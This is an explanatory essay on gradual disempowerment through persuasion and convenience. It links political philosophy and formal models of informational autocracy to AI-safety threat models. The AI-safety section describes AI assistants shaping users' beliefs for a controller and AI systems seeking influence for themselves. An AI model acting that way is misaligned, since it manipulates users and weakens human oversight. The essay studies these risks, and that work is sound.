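# Gradual disempowerment through persuasion and convenience rather than force

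## What it means to lose power without being forced

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to change the outcomes that matter to them, which happens in many small steps without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper about artificial intelligence, gave the idea its name, but political scientists and philosophers had worked on parts of it long before. People may lose control because someone manages what they believe, or because deciding for themselves has become more trouble than it is worth.

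Two invented cases show how people can lose power without being forced. A retired teacher sincerely votes for her president every five years. The television news she watches covers the hospitals he opens. A newspaper found out where the rest of the health budget went, then lost its advertisers and closed, and she never read the story. In another country, a man consults an AI assistant about his taxes, his medication and a local ballot measure. At first he checked its answers, but they were usually right and checking took twenty minutes, so after some months he stopped. Nobody has threatened either of them, and both would truthfully say they are doing what they want.

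### Coercion, persuasion, manipulation and convenience

Suppose a bank wants to keep a customer's savings. If it threatens to call in her business loan if she moves the money, that is coercion. If a clerk shows her an honest comparison of interest rates and she decides to stay, that is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or wants by communicating with them, honestly or not. If the clerk instead talks at length about a rival bank that collapsed and leaves out that the state repaid every depositor, that is manipulation, which is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Or the bank may do nothing, and she stays another ten years because its app works, her bills are paid automatically, and switching would take an afternoon. That is convenience, the saving of effort that leads people to hand over a task or decision without anyone arguing them into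 it.

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. One influential proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) covers at length, comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. This fits the clerk's omission but not nagging or guilt trips, which people usually notice. True statements can also be hard to classify. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate, and it is unclear whether a surgeon who picks the first wording on purpose has manipulated anyone.

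Research on AI persuasion faces the same difficulty. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, gives the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. A person or AI system told to change someone's mind will probably use both. When an experiment gives such instructions, a large effect therefore shows that opinions changed, but not whether anyone was fooled.

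Convenience can also be used against people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes about "sludge", deliberate efforts to make an action harder than it needs to be, such as a bank hiding the form that closes an account. Most convenience is more innocent. In his 2018 *New York Times* essay *The Tyranny of Convenience*, the law professor Tim Wu observed that once people have used a washing machine, washing clothes by hand seems irrational even where it might be cheaper. Wu grants that convenience frees people, especially those with the most drudgery in their lives, but he warns that "it can become a constraint on what we are willing to do".

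### Why consent does not settle the matter

The people in both opening cases agreed, and between adults that normally settles the matter. Most medical ethicists make an exception for manipulation, which they hold undermines consent. A patient who agreed because the doctor hid a risk, for example, has not really agreed. That exception plausibly covers the teacher, but not the man with the assistant, because nobody deceived him.

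The political theorist Steven Lukes extended the argument from what people know to what they want. Robert Dahl had looked for power in open conflict by asking whose preferences prevailed on key issues in New Haven. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people also control the agenda, so some grievances never come up for decision. Lukes added a third dimension, in which power shapes people's beliefs and desires so that no conflict arises. He asked whether the supreme exercise of power is not "to get others to have the desires you want them to have" (quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power*, 2013). If Lukes is right, the teacher's contentment is not evidence that she has kept her power.

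A voter's contentment doesn't show whether she has kept or lost power, since a competent president would also have contented voters. Claiming that other people's wants are not truly their own also comes close to claiming to know their real interests, which Isaiah Berlin warned could license coercing them for their own supposed good. James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and other forms of domination, thought that dominated people mostly see their situation clearly and only pretend to consent in public. Where that is so, they comply out of fear, and it is a mistake to say that their desires have been shaped.

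Philip Pettit's account of freedom avoids the question of real interests. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's will, even a kindly one. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit takes from Berlin the case of a prisoner who wants to get out. If freedom meant getting what one prefers, the prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. So a locked door reduces freedom even if nobody tries to open it. Pettit then supposes that every door is open but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will. People walk through as they please, but only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit's literary example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, which Prospect's *Just freedom* retells. Nora's husband denies her nothing, but she is still subject to his will.

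Pettit also holds that misleading someone about an option hinders their choice. By that standard the teacher was less free in the voting booth, although the ballot listed every candidate. In the assistant's case the doorkeeper is the controller, meaning a person, company or government able to decide what an AI system says or does to its users. Pettit's view seems to imply that the man is already less free if a controller could tilt his advice at will, even if it never does. Many readers will find that too strict, but Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be for the controller to interfere. A company that would lose its customers and be successfully sued for slanting advice has less of this power than one that would face no consequences.

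In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville wrote in 1840 about what happens to people who seldom decide anything. He feared that democracies would produce guardians rather than the tyrants of older societies. He imagined an "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" power that would see to people's security and pleasures, manage their main concerns and keep them in perpetual childhood. Such a power seldom forces anyone to act. Under it, in Henry Reeve's translation, "the will of man is not shattered, but softened, bent, and guided".

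Tocqueville thought elections would not cure citizens' dependence on the state, because they shake it off just long enough to choose a master and then go back to it. He considered the loss of small decisions especially dangerous, since people who never manage their own minor affairs lose the habit of judgment and then choose their rulers badly. He offered no measurements to support this conjecture. He also doubted that the arrangement could last, and called such a constitution a "short-lived monster" that would end either in freer institutions or in submission to a single master.

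### Telling a loss from good delegation

Not all reliance on others is sinister. People delegate constantly and are better off for it. A man who gives his tax return to an assistant and spends the evening with his children has, on most views, gained control over his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* repeats an example from Pettit in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now refuse her, but he does not dominate her, because he refuses on her terms and answers to her for it.

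Kulveit and colleagues leave open the research question of how to distinguish helpful AI from lost influence. A workable test of a standing arrangement is whether the people who handed over the decision can take it back without losses they can't bear, and whether they would notice in time to correct the arrangement if it were going wrong. Good delegation meets both conditions. If there is a lasting failure to meet either one, people have lost power, however pleasant the result. The test requires no opinion about what anyone ought to want, so Berlin's warning does not apply to it.

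People who use a washing machine keep power over their laundry, because they can see when shirts come out dirty and can still wash them in the sink. With surgery, the patient can't undo the removal of an appendix but can choose another surgeon next time, so the arrangement is still reversible. However, the patient can't judge the surgeon's work, and depends on other doctors, coroners and reporters who can, and who would speak up. Much of a society's ability to notice errors depends on a similar informed minority who can directly see how good a ruler or system really is.

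The teacher's arrangement fails here because, although she can vote the president out, the people who knew about the health budget no longer reach her. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes regimes that work this way. Informational autocracies survive mainly by convincing the public that the ruler is competent, with little open violence, whereas overt dictatorships survive by fear and make their violence known. An AI assistant that answered a large share of a population's questions would give its controller a similar hold over what people believe about that controller, again without threats.

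The man with the assistant is harder to classify. He could cancel his subscription tomorrow, but he has stopped checking the assistant's work, so he will notice errors only if they hurt him or if someone else is checking. Cancelling may also become harder if he forgets how to do his taxes or if the tax office comes to assume that everyone has an assistant. A society can also find delegation harder to undo than one person does. In an AXRP (2021) interview, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world that has delegated its work to a hundred billion AI "employees". Any one owner might regret it, but he said "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes" because almost everyone doing anything in that world, including the AI systems, would not want to.

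Both parts of the test are matters of degree, and nobody has established where the dangerous threshold is. The ability to notice errors is also hard to measure, because people don't complain about errors they haven't noticed.

### How the worry entered AI safety

Early writing on AI catastrophe mostly concerned a sudden takeover by a powerful system, though there were exceptions, such as Nick Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks, which included a slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values. Many later writers built on Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Its first half distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because there is no quick way to tell whether the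 help succeeded. Machine learning is very good at the first kind of task, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal. Companies would get better at looking useful, police forces at making people feel safe, and legislators at seeming to solve problems. People really would get richer for a while, and there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. He called this "going out with a whimper". The second half of his essay describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, a scenario that could end much more abruptly.

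Persuasion soon became a topic of its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* asked whether AI could take over a society's thinking without any sudden jump in capability, and quoted the writer Wei Dai's fear that people would be unable to join a discussion without risking their values. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) is more careful and more doubtful, and Barnes thought that the effects of persuasion on social media were probably overblown and that evolution should have left people hard for strangers to manipulate. But she argued that political campaigns lack personal time with each voter, while an AI companion or assistant would have plenty of it with its user. She described an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that its user also trusts it on matters he cannot check, lets it filter his news and becomes locked in to the product.

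In 2021 that assistant was hypothetical. Barnes estimated a 30% chance that, with around $100 million of dedicated effort, it would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. She called her numbers "very made-up". She also thought the whole threat was perhaps a tenth the size of the threat from standard alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue power against their makers' wishes.

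Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose power without anyone persuading them to give it up. Economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they need people's work and cooperation, they wrote, and competition to replace people with AI would remove that need without anyone planning it. They published a shorter version of the paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. The idea has since drawn criticism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats gradual scenarios as a separate class and identifies an assumption they share, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. It is fair to question that assumption, since a slow process leaves time for a backlash.

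### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody has observed an AI-driven loss of power of this kind from beginning to end, so the case rests on partial evidence. Formal models can show that such a loss follows from certain assumptions, and which of them matters most, but not whether those assumptions are true. Data on political regimes can show whether rulers have replaced terror with managing what people believe, and how long such rulers last. Applying those findings to AI assistants is still reasoning by analogy.

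Field experiments on media come closer to showing cause and effect. Researchers can compare people who received a television channel, or a way around censorship, with similar people who did not, and see what changed in ordinary life. Experiments with AI systems can measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion, or how a person's reliance (the share of their decisions that follow an assistant's advice) changes when the advice is wrong. Most of these AI experiments are short, and the participants know they are in a study.

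Usage records show what people do outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs or replacing their judgment. Such records end with the conversation, so researchers mostly have to guess what users did afterwards. To study the controller's side, auditors can put the same questions to many models and look for steering, which is a controller's deliberate shaping of the answers through training, instructions or filters. However, a slanted answer does not prove that the slant was intended or show whether any reader believed it.

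Reversibility is the hardest part to study because researchers would have to follow the same people or institutions for years to see whether they could still do without the assistant. Researchers can instead track early warning indicators, which are measurable things that should change before a loss of agency becomes hard to reverse. One example is how often users check an answer when an error would cost them money.

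## The formal theory of rule by shaping beliefs

Citizens know that rulers like to look good, so they should discount what state television says about the president. Economists who model dictatorship therefore have to explain why propaganda works at all. In most of their models, citizens know that the ruler may be lying and draw the best conclusions they can from what they see, so the explanation can't simply be that people are gullible.

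In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of this research, Egorov and Sonin (2026) give perhaps the simplest example, illustrated here with numbers. Suppose that 30% of rulers are strong, and that citizens want to keep strong rulers and remove weak ones. Without more information, they would remove any ruler, because he is probably weak. Now suppose that each ruler, before anyone knows whether he is strong, appoints an editor who recommends keeping every strong ruler and three in seven weak ones. Out of 100 rulers, the editors recommend keeping 30 strong ones and 30 weak ones. These recommendations are right half the time, which is just often enough for citizens to follow them, so 60 rulers stay in office although only 30 are strong. The citizens know exactly how biased the editor is, but they follow him because his reports are still informative. They would stop if he recommended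 keeping any more weak rulers.

The ruler gains from this only if he mostly leaves the editor alone. With these numbers, if he could secretly overrule the editor more than about 43% of the time, "keep him" would carry too little information to sway anyone. Egorov and Sonin think rulers can often commit to not interfering, since dictators appoint biased editors and set up censorship offices rather than edit the news in real time. Inattention also limits a ruler, because if following the news takes people some effort, the editor has to be more truthful to keep his audience.

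### A ruler, an informed minority and a public

The main model of informational autocracy has no editor and puts a price on each of the ruler's tools. It comes from Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015), and the formulas below are from the May 2016 draft. The ruler is either competent or incompetent, and a competent ruler is more likely to have a good economic year. The informed minority, which consists of several organised groups, sees whether the ruler is competent and how large the economy really is. Everyone else sees only their own living standards, the ruler's propaganda, and whatever criticism gets past the censors.

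An incompetent ruler has no money to spare in a bad year and loses power. In a good year, he can hold citizens' living standards to what a competent ruler would deliver in a bad year and spend the difference on shaping their beliefs. Citizens then can't tell from their living standards whether their ruler is competent but unlucky or incompetent but lucky.

He can spend the money in three ways:

- Propaganda, which here covers anything that makes the ruler's claim to competence more convincing, from slanted news to a quarrel with a neighbouring country that he can blame for the economy. A competent ruler convinces people for free. An incompetent one has to fake the evidence, and the more he spends the likelier he is to succeed.
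- Censorship, which blocks a share of the critical messages.
- Co-optation, which means paying members of the informed minority to keep quiet.

Finally, the public decides whether to revolt. It revolts if the propaganda is unconvincing, if it hears any criticism, or if living standards are lower than a competent ruler would ever allow. One critical message is enough because Guriev and Treisman assume that the informed can hide a ruler's incompetence but can't convincingly accuse a competent ruler of it. This is a strong assumption. Where false accusations circulate freely, citizens have to discount the true ones too, which should make it easier for an incompetent ruler to stay in power than it is in the model.

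Rational citizens may still support a bad ruler. Suppose there are 1,000 rulers, half of them competent. Competent rulers have a bad year 40% of the time, incompetent rulers have a good year 30% of the time, and an incompetent ruler in a good year manages to look competent 32% of the time (a figure explained below). Then 200 competent rulers have mediocre living standards and a clean record. Of the 500 incompetent rulers, 150 have a good year, and 48 of those look the same as the 200 competent ones. A citizen who sees mediocre living standards, convincing propaganda and no criticism should put the probability that her ruler is competent at 200 in 248, or 81%. It is rational for her to support him, even though 48 of the 248 rulers who look like this are incompetent.

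If the same thing happens the next year, her confidence rises to about 95%. An incompetent ruler's reputation can therefore improve with time even though people never live well. This is rare, though, because fewer than one in ten incompetent rulers in this example survive the first year. Guriev and Treisman show only that it is possible for such rulers to last.

The deception also depends on the ruler not having too much money. If good years are much better than bad ones, citizens realise that almost any incompetent ruler who has a good year could afford a clean record, so they no longer find a clean record reassuring. Guriev and Treisman suggest that people might reach the same conclusion by noticing that comparable countries are doing much better. In another possible equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone), citizens accept nothing less than good-year living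 standards. Incompetent rulers then always fall, but so do competent ones who have a bad year.

### The price of silence

The incompetent ruler's odds depend on a few quantities. The values in the right-hand column are only illustrative, and the total population is set to 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | money the ruler can divert in a good year | 4 |
| P̂ | cost of propaganda that is certain to convince | 10 |
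| X̂ | cost of blocking all criticism if every group speaks out | 8 |
| I | size of the informed minority | |
| N | number of groups in the informed minority | |
| θ̄ | probability that a new ruler would be competent | |
| β | future value to each citizen of a competent ruler over an incompetent one | |
| K | cost to each citizen of overthrowing the ruler | |
| α | cost of buying silence relative to the cost of propaganda | 0.25 |

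The ruler survives a good year if his propaganda convinces people and no criticism reaches them. Spending P on propaganda convinces them with probability P/P̂. If he pays every group to keep quiet, there is no criticism, so his survival depends on how much money he has left for propaganda after the bribes.

Each group weighs the bribe against what it would gain by speaking out. Replacing an incompetent ruler is worth βθ̄ − K to each person, which is the chance of getting a competent successor times the value of having one, minus the cost of the upheaval. But one group's protest changes the outcome only if the public happens to hear that group's message, which has a probability of 1/N, and only if the propaganda would otherwise have saved the ruler, which has a probability of P/P̂. Multiply these together for a minority of size I, and the total bill for silence is αP, where

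α = (βθ̄ − K)I / (P̂N).

So every unit of propaganda costs another α in bribes. The ruler can afford P = B/(1 + α), and his probability of surviving a good year is

B / (P̂(1 + α)).

In the example he spends 3.2 on propaganda and 0.8 on bribes, and survives with probability 3.2/10, or 0.32. If he censors instead, every group speaks out, and he does best to split his money equally between propaganda and censorship. That gives him a probability of

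B² / (4P̂X̂).

If he puts 2 units into each, he blocks a quarter of the criticism and has a one-in-five chance of convincing people. He survives only if both efforts succeed, so his probability of survival is 0.05.

If the informed minority is ten times larger but the number of groups stays the same, α rises to 2.5, bribes take 2.9 of the ruler's 4 units, and his odds with co-optation fall from 0.32 to about 0.11. Multiplying out the bottom of the formula gives P̂ + (βθ̄ − K)I/N, which is the cost of convincing the public plus the cost of silencing the informed. The first cost stays at 10, while the second rises from 2.5 to 25. Cheaper propaganda therefore helps a ruler much more when few people know the truth. If its cost halves, his odds rise from 0.32 to 0.53 with the small minority, but only from 0.11 to 0.13 with the large one.

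Co-optation and censorship are substitutes in this model, since both stop the informed from reaching the public. If the ruler has bought off everyone, the censors have nothing to block. Propaganda complements both, because its chance of success is multiplied by the chance that nobody contradicts it. These results hold when the members of the informed minority are all alike. Guriev and Treisman find that if some members would feel worse than others about taking the money, the ruler may buy off those who mind less and censor the rest, and the two tools then complement each other.

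When silence is cheap, as it is with α = 0.25, the ruler will always buy it, and the 0.05 chance of survival is what he would get if he censored instead. Censorship can be an equilibrium only if α is above 2. With α = 2.5, censoring and buying silence are both possible equilibria, and a ruler may get stuck in the worse one. Suppose everybody expects the informed to speak out, and he has put 2 units into censorship and 2 into propaganda. The informed know that this much propaganda will probably fool more people, so speaking out matters more to them. Buying them all off would now take 3.75 of his 4 units, so he keeps censoring and survives with a probability of 0.05, although he could have had 0.11 if they had expected one another to take the money. Guriev and Treisman think something like this may explain why otherwise similar dictatorships differ so much. In 2013, for example, Iran had the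 world's strictest limits on internet content, while Morocco, whose royal family has long preferred patronage, had some of the loosest.

### Does it help to have many critics?

Because N is in the denominator of α, an informed minority is cheaper to bribe when it is divided. One newspaper among a hundred will settle for a small bribe because its story will probably make no difference. If the informed minority and the number of groups both grow tenfold, the ruler's odds don't change.

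An older model of media capture in democracies, by Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat, reaches the opposite conclusion. According to *State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2015), a politician in that model bribes the media only if the total cost is not too high, and the cost grows with the number of outlets he has to bribe. The difference seems to depend on how likely the public is to hear a single outlet. Guriev and Treisman assume that the public hears one message picked at random from those the groups send, so a single honest newspaper among a hundred is heard 1% of the time. If instead everyone would hear about a scandal as soon as any newspaper printed it, each newspaper could bring the ruler down alone and would charge accordingly for its silence. N then drops out of the formula. With ten groups, the cost of silence in the example would rise from 2.5 to 25, which would hurt the ruler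 as much as making the minority ten times as large.

Neither assumption is right everywhere. A video of a massacre may spread from a single phone to everyone, while a careful report on hospital procurement may never spread beyond the website that published it. It also matters who the informed are. Guriev and Treisman mostly mean people with access to private media, but they note that the informed could be a circle of top generals who know that the ruler is failing, with ordinary officers and soldiers as the public. That reading may be the more important one, since Egorov and Sonin cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002.

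### Why violence gives a ruler away

The ruler can also spend money on police and soldiers, which raises K, the cost of revolt. In the draft he uses major repression only when bribes, censorship and propaganda can no longer keep him in office. Citizens who see soldiers firing on a crowd can infer that he is incompetent, because a competent ruler would have had better options. Threatening individual members of the informed minority is more useful to him, because frightened people accept smaller bribes. But if the public finds out, it also concludes that he is incompetent, since a competent ruler would have had no critics to threaten. He therefore threatens them only where he can probably hide it.

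This may be why exposure can do so much damage. Guriev and Treisman cite Ukraine in 2000, where a tape that apparently implicated President Kuchma in the killing of a journalist set off the demonstrations that ultimately led to the Orange Revolution.

The argument relies on two assumptions that a critic could reasonably reject. First, Guriev and Treisman assume that a ruler could not make revolt pointless even by spending his entire windfall on police. They acknowledge that a ruler who could do so would always choose it and need no other tool. They believe that changes in the world economy, the media and society have made brute force too expensive, which is plausible for many countries but plainly false for some.

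The other assumption is that people care only about how well the ruler runs the country, so nobody has any reason to oppose a competent one. Lee Kuan Yew, whom Guriev and Treisman use as an example of competence, held more than 100 political prisoners early in his rule of Singapore. People may oppose an able ruler because they want a free press or belong to a group he mistreats, and he may lock them up for it. Guriev and Treisman concede that leaving freedom out might seem cynical, but answer that under an informational autocracy "members of the general public are not aware of their loss of freedom". That may well be true of the public, but it is harder to believe of the informed minority.

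### Which regime the theory predicts

By the time the paper was published in a journal as *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020), its main result had become a prediction about which kind of regime appears where, based on the size of the informed minority. If that minority is small, overt dictatorship prevails. Above a certain size, informational autocracy does better. Once the informed are too numerous to bribe or censor, democracy replaces it. "Democracy" here means only that the ruler spends all his resources on living standards and accepts that he may lose power.

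Guriev and Treisman's *Informational Autocrats* adds a second variable, how attentive ordinary people are to political messages. At middling levels of development, either democracy or informational autocracy can emerge, depending on how well political communication reaches the public.

The formula above implies that a small informed minority costs little to silence. The theory still predicts overt dictatorship where that minority is small, because the choice of method also depends on what a ruler would lose by using violence. In the 2016 draft, Guriev and Treisman write that economic development makes manipulation harder but, they believe, makes mass repression harder still. Educated police officers are more reluctant to shoot, entrepreneurs emigrate, and foreign investors leave. A ruler of a poor country with little to lose in this way may prefer terror even though lying would also be easy.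 The prediction about poor countries therefore depends on how fast the losses from violence rise with development, which only data on actual regimes can show.

### Citizens who know but do not act

In Guriev and Treisman's model, the public has no trouble organising, so it removes a ruler it thinks is incompetent. Many other economists consider organising the hard part. In a standard model that Egorov and Sonin describe, joining a revolt benefits a person only if the revolt succeeds, and it succeeds only if enough people join. For a regime of middling strength, there are then two stable outcomes. Either everyone revolts or everyone stays at home, in each case because everyone else is doing the same.

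Propaganda can work without making anyone think better of the ruler. Shadmehr and Bernhardt summarise a 2013 model by Chris Edmond in which each citizen has some private information about how strong the regime is, and the regime can spend resources to look stronger than it is. People who overestimate its strength expect a revolt to fail, so they don't join one. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argues that people need not even believe the propaganda. A government that can fill screens and classrooms with clumsy slogans shows that it has the resources and discipline to control society, and citizens who laugh at the slogans may still draw that conclusion.

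The theories differ on whether people have been misled at all. Under Guriev and Treisman's theory, a truthful newspaper could bring the ruler down. If Edmond or Huang is right, it might only tell people what they already think, and a large public demonstration would be more dangerous. Romania in December 1989 seems to fit the second description better. Nicolae Ceausescu called a mass meeting to show how much support he had. Egorov and Sonin say the recording shows that the crowd's anger surprised him, but it probably did not surprise many people in the crowd.

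Chinese censorship offers some evidence for both views. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors allowed much criticism of the government but blocked posts that could help people act together, as a regime worried about coordination would. However, Talgatova's (2026) review of the field, *Information Control in Autocracies*, cites later studies in which censors also removed criticism that didn't call for action, particularly when it challenged the Communist Party's right to rule.

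### What people conclude from silence

In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model, citizens who hear no bad news must judge whether there was none or whether the ruler suppressed it. The media discover, with some probability, how well the regime is doing. If the news is bad, the ruler can pay to suppress it. Citizens who hear nothing think somewhat less of him because they know he may be hiding something.

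Citizens' suspicion limits how much bad news a ruler can hide. Silence is normal where the media are weak, so he can hide even moderately bad news. But if journalists usually find things out, silence looks suspicious, so he suppresses only the worst stories.

Shadmehr and Bernhardt also find that the ruler would always be better off if he could commit to censoring slightly less than he does. When a damaging story arrives, he compares the cost of suppressing it with the risk that it starts a revolt. He ignores the harm to public trust because citizens' distrust of silence depends on how much they expect him to censor in general, which a single secret decision can't change. If he could make a credible commitment, for example by leaving censorship to officials bound by a published rule, a few more bad stories would get out, but citizens would trust him more whenever there was no news.

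So technology that makes censorship more expensive can help the ruler. A small rise in cost hurts him when censorship is nearly free, but once it is expensive enough, a further rise helps him because people know that he now censors less. A ruler whom citizens already want to remove would rather face a very strong press than a very weak one, since unexpected good news may be the only thing that can save him.

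### Propaganda backed by force

*The Dictator's Dilemma* (Gitmez and Sonin, 2023) and *Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies* (Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin, 2025) argue that violence and persuasion work best together. This is the most direct challenge to Guriev and Treisman, who treat violence as what a ruler falls back on when persuasion fails.

The example of the biased editor shows why. In that example, 30% of rulers were strong, and citizens kept a ruler if they thought he was at least 50% likely to be strong. Suppose the regime now punishes protesters, so that people revolt only if they are more than two-thirds sure the ruler is weak. Without the editor, they are 70% sure and still revolt, so punishment alone keeps no ruler in office. But punishment lets the editor lie more. Out of every 100 rulers, he can now praise 60 of the 70 weak ones along with all 30 strong ones. His praise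 is then right only a third of the time, which is just enough to stop people from revolting. Punishment and the editor together keep 90 rulers in office, compared with 60 for the editor alone.

Repression also helps when the regime can target it. Gitmez and colleagues find that a regime that can imprison or drive out its less supportive citizens manipulates the rest more intensively. They also find that propaganda is weaker in diverse societies, presumably because one message has to persuade people with very different starting views. A regime in a diverse country therefore relies more on force, and can gain by making the country less diverse. Gitmez and Sonin find that when citizens choose their own sources of information, the dictator can do no better than to address everyone publicly.

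*A Price Theory of Propaganda* reaches a similar conclusion by treating political support as something a politician has to buy with patronage, public services or policy concessions. Propaganda makes compliance less distasteful, so he can offer people less in return. He saves the most when his supporters have no alternative to him, and coercion helps to deny them one. A politician without rivals also uses more propaganda than one who has to compete.

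The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In Guriev and Treisman's formula, the more people stand to lose by revolting, the less the ruler has to spend on silence, which leaves more money for propaganda. With the large informed minority, if the police halved the cost of silence at no expense to the ruler, his odds would rise from 0.11 to 0.18. But Guriev and Treisman add that police cost more than they are worth to a ruler who can still manage by other means, and that visible violence signals to the public that he is incompetent. If force is cheap, or if people see it as normal or think the victims deserved it, much of their case that force is a last resort no longer holds, though the rest of their model still works.

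The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that repression also makes an autocrat less secure, because he no longer learns how discontented people are. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) puts this argument into a formal model, but finds that rulers who can manage information well, for instance by holding partly competitive elections, may end up repressing people more.

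## What data on autocracies show, and how two such regimes changed

If rulers have come to rely more on shaping beliefs, dictatorships should have become less violent and should try harder to hide the violence they still use. Guriev and Treisman tested this with a dataset of authoritarian control techniques. It covers leaders who first came to power after 1945 and held it for at least five consecutive years in a non-democracy.

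They used more than 950 sources, including human rights reports and truth commissions, to estimate how many nonviolent people each government killed for political reasons up to 2015. They counted protesters shot by police and prisoners who died in custody, but not deaths in fighting between two armed sides. They divided each total by the leader's years in office and grouped the leaders by the decade they took power. For political prisoners, they used the year in which each leader held the most, because complete annual counts do not exist.

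| Share of dictators who | Earlier cohort | 2000s cohort |
|---|---|---|
| had more than ten political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| held more than 100 political prisoners in their worst year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| faced allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |
| first took office through an election | 14% (1970s) | 56% |

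The 28% for the 2000s cohort is nine of only 32 leaders. One was Syria's Bashar al-Assad, who averaged nearly 1,500 killings a year. The estimates are rough. Guriev and Treisman trust them only to distinguish rulers whose killings differ by orders of magnitude, such as Uganda's Idi Amin, with tens of thousands a year, and Uzbekistan's Islam Karimov, with hundreds.

Neither the decline in civil wars nor the shorter time recent dictators have had to commit atrocities explains the decline in killings. When Guriev and Treisman left out leaders who faced civil wars or major insurgencies and kept only those who had left office within ten years, the share with more than ten killings a year fell even further, from 61% in the 1970s cohort to 17% in the 2000s cohort. The prisoner figures are less reliable because a leader who took office in the 1970s may have had decades to reach his worst year, while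 one who took office in the 2000s had at most about fifteen years.

### What the counts can miss

Hidden repression is a harder problem because the theory predicts it. Romania's Nicolae Ceausescu told his security chief to arrest dissidents as embezzlers or speculators. Fidel Castro jailed some dissidents for more than ten years, while his brother Raúl usually held them for a few days. A ruler who uses such methods looks milder in the data than he is. But human rights groups now watch dictators more closely than they did in the 1970s, so recent abuses are more likely to be counted. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Killings are harder to disguise than political arrests, so the fall in killings is the more convincing result.

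A low count may also mean that people are already frightened. Guriev and Treisman point out that a dictator who is brutal at first may not need to be brutal again for years, which is partly why they average over his whole time in office. Averaging doesn't help when a ruler inherits his predecessor's reputation for brutality, as Raúl Castro did.

The data also can't show why violence fell. Guriev and Treisman favour the explanation that higher education spread, which happened as killings declined. But in the same period the Cold War ended, the human rights movement grew, and more economies came to depend on foreign trade and investment.

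There is some direct evidence that violence is riskier for rulers in richer countries, which the theory needs to explain why poor countries have overt dictatorships. Guriev and Treisman cite a study of 46 crackdowns between 1989 and 2011 in which governments killed more than 25 people at unarmed protests. The killings set off wider protest in 30% of cases and defections from the security forces in 17%. They backfired more often where incomes were higher and opposition media existed. But in at least half the cases neither happened, so rulers can often risk even a large massacre.

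### What rulers talk about and what citizens notice

A ruler who wants to seem competent can be expected to talk about hospitals and wages, while one who rules by fear can be expected to talk about enemies. Guriev and Treisman compared speeches to the general public by seven overt dictators, including Stalin, Hitler and Kim Jong Un, with those of six democratic leaders and five informational autocrats: Lee Kuan Yew, Vladimir Putin, Hugo Chávez of Venezuela, Rafael Correa of Ecuador and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan. They counted how many of each leader's words came from three lists.

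| Average share of words about | Overt dictators | Informational autocrats | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| violence | 1.41% | 0.51% | 0.65% |
| economic performance | 0.99% | 2.28% | 1.87% |
| public services | 0.12% | 0.58% | 0.32% |

By this measure, Stalin's speeches were about as violent as a prosecutor's closing argument in Radovan Karadžić's war crimes trial, and Lee's resembled International Monetary Fund briefings.

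Guriev and Treisman chose the informational autocrats mainly for their low levels of repression, not for how they spoke, so the result isn't circular. But it relies on 18 leaders, and most of the overt dictators are from an earlier era. The era probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because democrats of that time, such as Franklin Roosevelt and Jawaharlal Nehru, mostly sounded different from the dictators.

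The theory also requires that the public not notice the manipulation. Guriev and Treisman used the Gallup World Poll for 2006 to 2017, which interviews around 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. They compared how people who had completed higher education and everyone else in the same country and year answered a question about whether the media in their country have a lot of freedom. Where the press is free, the two groups are equally likely to say that the media are free. As press freedom declines, the educated become less likely than others to say so, by up to almost 8 percentage points.

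Educated people in authoritarian states were also less likely to approve of the country's leaders, while in the most established democracies they were, if anything, more likely to approve. Educated people in authoritarian states reported higher satisfaction with their own lives, so their disapproval didn't simply reflect unhappiness.

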